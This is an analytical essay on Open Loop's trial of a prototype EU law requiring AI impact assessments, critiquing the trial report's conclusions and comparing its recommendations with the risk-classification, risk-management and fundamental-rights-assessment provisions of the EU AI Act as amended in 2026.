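In their analysis of the results, Andrade and Kontschieder call the prototype law on its own "only partly successful", because companies struggled to find risks that were not central to how their systems work. A few pages later, they conclude that the law succeeded overall in getting developers and deployers to carry out effective risk assessments.

Of the four things a deployer should be able to do, the companies generally managed the two that Open Loop's report considers most important, identifying risks and formulating measures. Most companies neither rated their risks nor assessed whether the measures reduced them enough. The report calls the assessment effective partly because its main indicator of success was only whether the law had contributed to companies identifying risks and considering measures. The companies' comments suggest that it had.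 But an assessment that leaves out the severity of the risks and the effect of the measures cannot show whether a system is safe to deploy, so "effective" is too strong a word.

The publicity left out the report's qualifications. On the day the report came out, Facebook called the results "very promising". Open Loop's *Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA)*, a later summary on the programme's website, states that the trial "demonstrated the effectiveness" of these assessments but does not mention that most companies skipped two of the four tasks.

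Andrade and Kontschieder defend the small sample because their aims were qualitative, and argue that the smartphone surveys let them observe how companies carried out an assessment in their everyday work. Keepler describes surveys and workshops in which participants simulated the process and commented on its clarity, difficulty and effectiveness, a method closer to self-reporting than to observation.

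Such comments can show where a law's wording is unclear, but the claims about effectiveness need different evidence. The organisers could have given the same system to two teams, one with the playbook and one without, and had outside experts compare the risks each team found and missed.

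## What the report advised and what EU law did

From the trial, Andrade and Kontschieder draw eight recommendations for lawmakers. The table groups them by the finding behind each.

| Finding in the trial | Advice to lawmakers |
|---|---|
| Companies could follow the procedure | Use a procedure, not a list, to determine which systems are high-risk; use its results to decide which obligations apply |
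| Companies found new risks with the playbook | Publish detailed guidance together with the law; specify the values at stake and how they can conflict |
| Companies mostly missed structural risks | Define the risks that companies must look for as specifically as possible |
| Most companies did not rate their risks or judge their measures | Require reasons for the choice of measures and for accepting any residual risk |
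| Allegro.ai fitted none of the roles | Develop a better classification of the parties involved |
| The ADIA overlapped with the DPIA | Integrate the two in law |

The advice on guidance has the best support, because four companies named new risks once they had the playbook. Andrade and Kontschieder conclude that guidance should come out the same day as the law, so companies do not have to wait for regulators or courts to interpret the law.

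The trial did not test matching obligations to each system's risk, and the prototype law had no scale of risk levels. Andrade and Kontschieder point to Canada, where a federal agency's system gets an impact level from 1 to 4, and each level brings its own duties, such as peer review or public notice.

One participant said the main challenge was "to be imaginative enough in contemplating the types of harm". Andrade and Kontschieder reply that a law that requires moral imagination may not be clear enough, and want lawmakers to specify the risks "clearly and narrowly". Clear definitions would help companies, but narrow ones could exclude the harms that companies had most trouble seeing, such as an insurer's use of RiAtlas's health classifications. Andrade and Kontschieder suggest improving the playbook's guidance on such harms, and do not propose dropping them.

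### The amended Article 4

Andrade and Kontschieder also rewrote Article 4 of the prototype law. A full ADIA would now have to include three more things:

- a determination of how significant the risks are;
- an explanation of why the planned measures are adequate;
- an assessment of whether deploying the system is legitimate and necessary.

The first two cover the steps that most companies had skipped. The third goes further, because an honest answer could be that the company should not deploy the system. The new text also clarifies that the three cases in Article 4.3 are only examples of high risk, because some companies had read them as a complete list.

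The redraft does not follow all of the report's own advice. Andrade and Kontschieder want deployers to document conflicts between values and justify accepting any residual risk, but the amended article does not expressly require either. The deployer still decides whether the remaining risk is high enough to consult the authority.

The report describes no second test of the amended text. Better wording may remind companies to rate their risks, but it would not explain how to do so.

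### Procedure instead of prescription

Andrade and Kontschieder's main recommendation addresses the question that divided Facebook and the Commission. They call a procedure a "sound and workable alternative" to a list of sectors and uses, and claim it "will do a better job" of helping organisations assess risks in context. The trial gives the first claim some support, because a handful of startups completed a shortened procedure. But no company applied a list-based rule, so the trial cannot show that a procedure works better. To compare the two methods, the organisers could have classified each system both ways and had outside experts judge which method missed serious risks or flagged harmless systems.

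The results give some reason to prefer a list of high-risk uses, because companies that judged their own risks mostly missed the structural ones. Andrade and Kontschieder argue that such risks are too uncertain and complex for rigid categories and therefore need a robust procedure. But if the law names recruitment software as high-risk, its maker does not have to work out that it could shut people out of jobs. The problem also extends beyond this trial. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues observe in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* that companies' impact assessment reports often focus on particular aspects, such as privacy, and neglect how people use the systems in practice.

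Some arguments for a procedure do not depend on the trial. AI systems can change after deployment, and sector is a poor guide to the risk of a particular use. Andrade and Kontschieder note that researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI objected in 2020 that the White Paper's yes-or-no test did not follow the EU's own method of combining the probability of a harm with its severity. These are good reasons to distrust a crude list of sectors, but weaker reasons to distrust a list of specific uses that the Commission can update.

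Andrade and Kontschieder answer the worry that companies will overlook risks in two ways, one of which is that guidance helped the companies notice more risks. It did help at least some of them, but the most helpful parts of the playbook were its lists of values and harms. The playbook's success is therefore better evidence for combining a procedure with lists than for choosing one over the other.

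They also reply that a list can create a presumption of high risk, which a company could rebut through its own assessment. They cite the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank funded by a law firm and member companies, which suggested this in June 2020. The compromise is sensible in principle, but to rebut the presumption a company has to judge how serious a risk is and whether its measures reduce it enough, and most companies in the trial did neither.

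The recommendation also matches what Facebook, the trial's sponsor, had told the Commission beforehand. The report discloses this. Facebook's interest does not make the advice wrong, and academics in Grenoble had also proposed self-assessment modelled on the DPIA. The trial's design is more worrying, because no result could have favoured the Commission's approach. When companies missed risks, Andrade and Kontschieder concluded that the companies needed more guidance, and did not consider whether someone else should assess the risks.

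### Who checks the company's judgement

In 2020, rights bodies also asked for impact assessments, but broader ones than Facebook had proposed. According to Andrade and Kontschieder, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights recommended that legislators consider mandatory assessments covering the full range of fundamental rights. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wanted any application that put individual rights at risk to undergo a separate human rights assessment in addition to the general one.

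Other proposals gave outsiders a role in assessment. The AI Now Institute, a research centre, had designed an assessment for public agencies that would help affected communities challenge claims about a system and decide whether its use was acceptable at all. GoodAI, a Czech AI company, suggested testing centres where firms could voluntarily submit their systems for ongoing assessment. The prototype law gave no role to affected people or outside testers.

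Andrade and Kontschieder urged the Commission to follow the example of its own Digital Services Act, proposed in December 2020. The proposal required very large online platforms, a group that would include Facebook, to assess and mitigate the risks of their services. Andrade and Kontschieder presented this as a procedural approach but did not mention that the proposal also required yearly independent audits. It therefore combined self-assessment with an outside check, which the prototype law lacked.

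### From the workshop to the legislators

Some of the people involved in EU policy on AI heard about the trial. Andrade and Kontschieder thank workshop participants including Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament who later drafted its industry committee's opinion on the AI Act, and Martin Ulbrich, who worked on AI policy at the Commission. They also thank Emilia Gómez, a researcher at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and Bojana Bellamy, the president of CIPL.

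The list of participants gives no affiliations, so it does not show which of them were national officials. Andrade and Kontschieder do not attribute any comment to an official either. People who took part in a workshop had a chance to hear the results, but their participation does not show that the results changed the law.

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 shows little sign of such an effect. It dropped the White Paper's test of sector and use, which many others had also criticised, and replaced it with a list of high-risk uses, which was still prescriptive by Andrade and Kontschieder's definition. The proposal also called the deployer the "user", the word that the trial had found potentially confusing. Legislators switched to "deployer" only later in the negotiations.

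The proposal did not require deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. The Parliament added this duty in its 2023 position. The duty resembles an ADIA, but the Agency for Fundamental Rights had recommended something similar before the report came out, so the resemblance is weak evidence of Open Loop's influence.

In June and July 2022, Open Loop ran another test, this time of the proposal itself, with Estonia's economic affairs and justice ministries and Malta's digital authority (Andrade and Zarra, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). According to Open Loop, 62 participants from more than 50 companies commented on selected articles of the proposal. One of the programme's stated goals was to inform the negotiations on the Act.

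This test corrected some weaknesses of the first. It had more participants and public partners, and it used a real legislative text. But it again relied partly on companies' opinions of the rules, which can improve the drafting but cannot show whether a list or a procedure is better at finding dangerous systems.

### The AI Act's list and its exemptions

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs a third-party check. It can also be high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as recruitment, education, credit and policing.

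In July 2026 the EU changed the Act by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment kept both routes but postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered through product law. The original date for most of them was 2 August 2026.

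Article 6 also has an exemption that resembles a rebuttable presumption. A provider can conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk because its role is limited. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A system's role may be limited if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents, or does preparatory work for a human assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider must document its assessment, which national authorities can request, and register the system in a public EU database. The EU simplified this registration in 2026 but kept it.

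Facebook's proposal would have let a company rebut the presumption by showing that it had suitable safeguards, whereas the AI Act requires it to show that the system's role is minor. A company with a powerful recruitment tool therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by promising monthly audits. This makes the exemption harder to apply too broadly, and it does not depend on the judgement that companies in the trial found most difficult.

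The systems from the trial show how the list works in practice:

- *Feedzai:* Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness but expressly excludes detecting financial fraud. Feedzai's system would therefore probably fall outside the list, although it can help keep someone from getting a bank account.
- *Evo:* Setting prices in shops is not on the list, so neither Evo nor its clients would have to assess the effect on shoppers' autonomy under the high-risk rules.
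- *RiAtlas:* Software that helps doctors make clinical decisions is often a medical device that needs a third-party check. If so, RiAtlas's system would be high-risk through product law.

Feedzai is the best example in favour of a procedure. The company saw that its system could deny some groups access to banking, but the list leaves the system out. However, the EU chose to exclude fraud detection, so this is a disagreement about policy rather than an unforeseen danger. The list also leaves out Evo's system, but Evo, unlike Feedzai, did not see the risk to autonomy until the playbook drew attention to it.

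In 2020, Facebook had objected mainly to outside reviews before deployment, and on this point the Act came closer to its position. The Act decides in advance which uses are high-risk, but most providers of systems listed in Annex III can do the conformity assessment themselves. Among these systems, outside bodies have a role only for biometric ones, as the European Union confirmed in 2026.

The European Union now examines AI built into very large platforms first through the risk assessments, measures and audits under the Digital Services Act. Andrade and Kontschieder asked for similar consistency between the two laws but left out audits. The EU's AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

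### Risk management and shared duties

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the two steps that most companies in the trial missed. The provider of a high-risk system must identify, estimate and evaluate foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopt measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Like the prototype law, the Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

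Unlike Article 4 of the prototype law, Article 9 binds the provider, not the deployer. It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. This suits functional risks, such as biased data, better than structural risks, which often depend on what a bank or hospital does with the results.

The Omnibus did not change the text of Article 9, but the European Union can now limit how it applies to some products if other EU law protects people at least as well. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify these cases and issue guidelines that help manufacturers include AI risks in the risk management they already do. The report likewise advised building on existing processes, though here the processes come from product safety law.

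Article 25 deals with the problem that Allegro.ai exposed. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and a supplier of its tools, services or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. In 2026 the European Union expressly added suppliers of AI models. A supplier can therefore have duties without counting as the system's developer. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Allegro.ai offered both open-source and enterprise software, so whether it was exempt could have depended on which version its customer used.

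The article also makes a company the new provider if it turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, for instance by changing its purpose. Under the 2026 wording, the original provider must help the new one by sharing documentation and known weaknesses and, where relevant, giving access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. The prototype law put no such duty on the developer.

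### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The closest equivalent to an ADIA is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. As in the prototype law, the deployer has to do it before using the system, but most deployers of high-risk systems are exempt. As Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, the duty applies to public authorities, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems that assess creditworthiness or set prices for life or health insurance.

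The duty covers only uses listed in Annex III. A public hospital using RiAtlas's system would therefore not have to do this assessment if the system were high-risk only as a medical device. The prototype law would have required a full ADIA from any deployer whose system was likely to pose a high risk.

Article 27 is also stricter in that its original text requires the deployer to send its results to the market surveillance authority (European Union, 2024). The authority does not have to approve them, but unlike under the prototype law, it learns about every assessment, including those in which the deployer sees no serious problem.

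The Act now links the rights assessment more closely to the DPIA, as Andrade and Kontschieder recommended. The 2024 text said only that the rights assessment should "complement" an existing DPIA. Since the 2026 amendment, deployers can refer to the relevant sections of their DPIA or copy them into the rights assessment. This saves work, but it may also encourage them to reuse a data protection assessment without thinking much about other rights. Andrade and Kontschieder do not report that companies with DPIA experience found more structural risks than other companies.

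The Act's delays support the report's advice to publish guidance together with the law. In 2026 the European Union cited late standards and guidance as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Article 27 already required the AI Office to provide a questionnaire for the rights assessment, but set no deadline. The EU now wants the questionnaire to allow references to the DPIA.

Article 27 has much the same gap as the original Article 4.4. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, whom this is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong, but the article does not expressly require it to rate these harms or explain why its measures are enough. The AI Office could close the gap by asking for both in that questionnaire.
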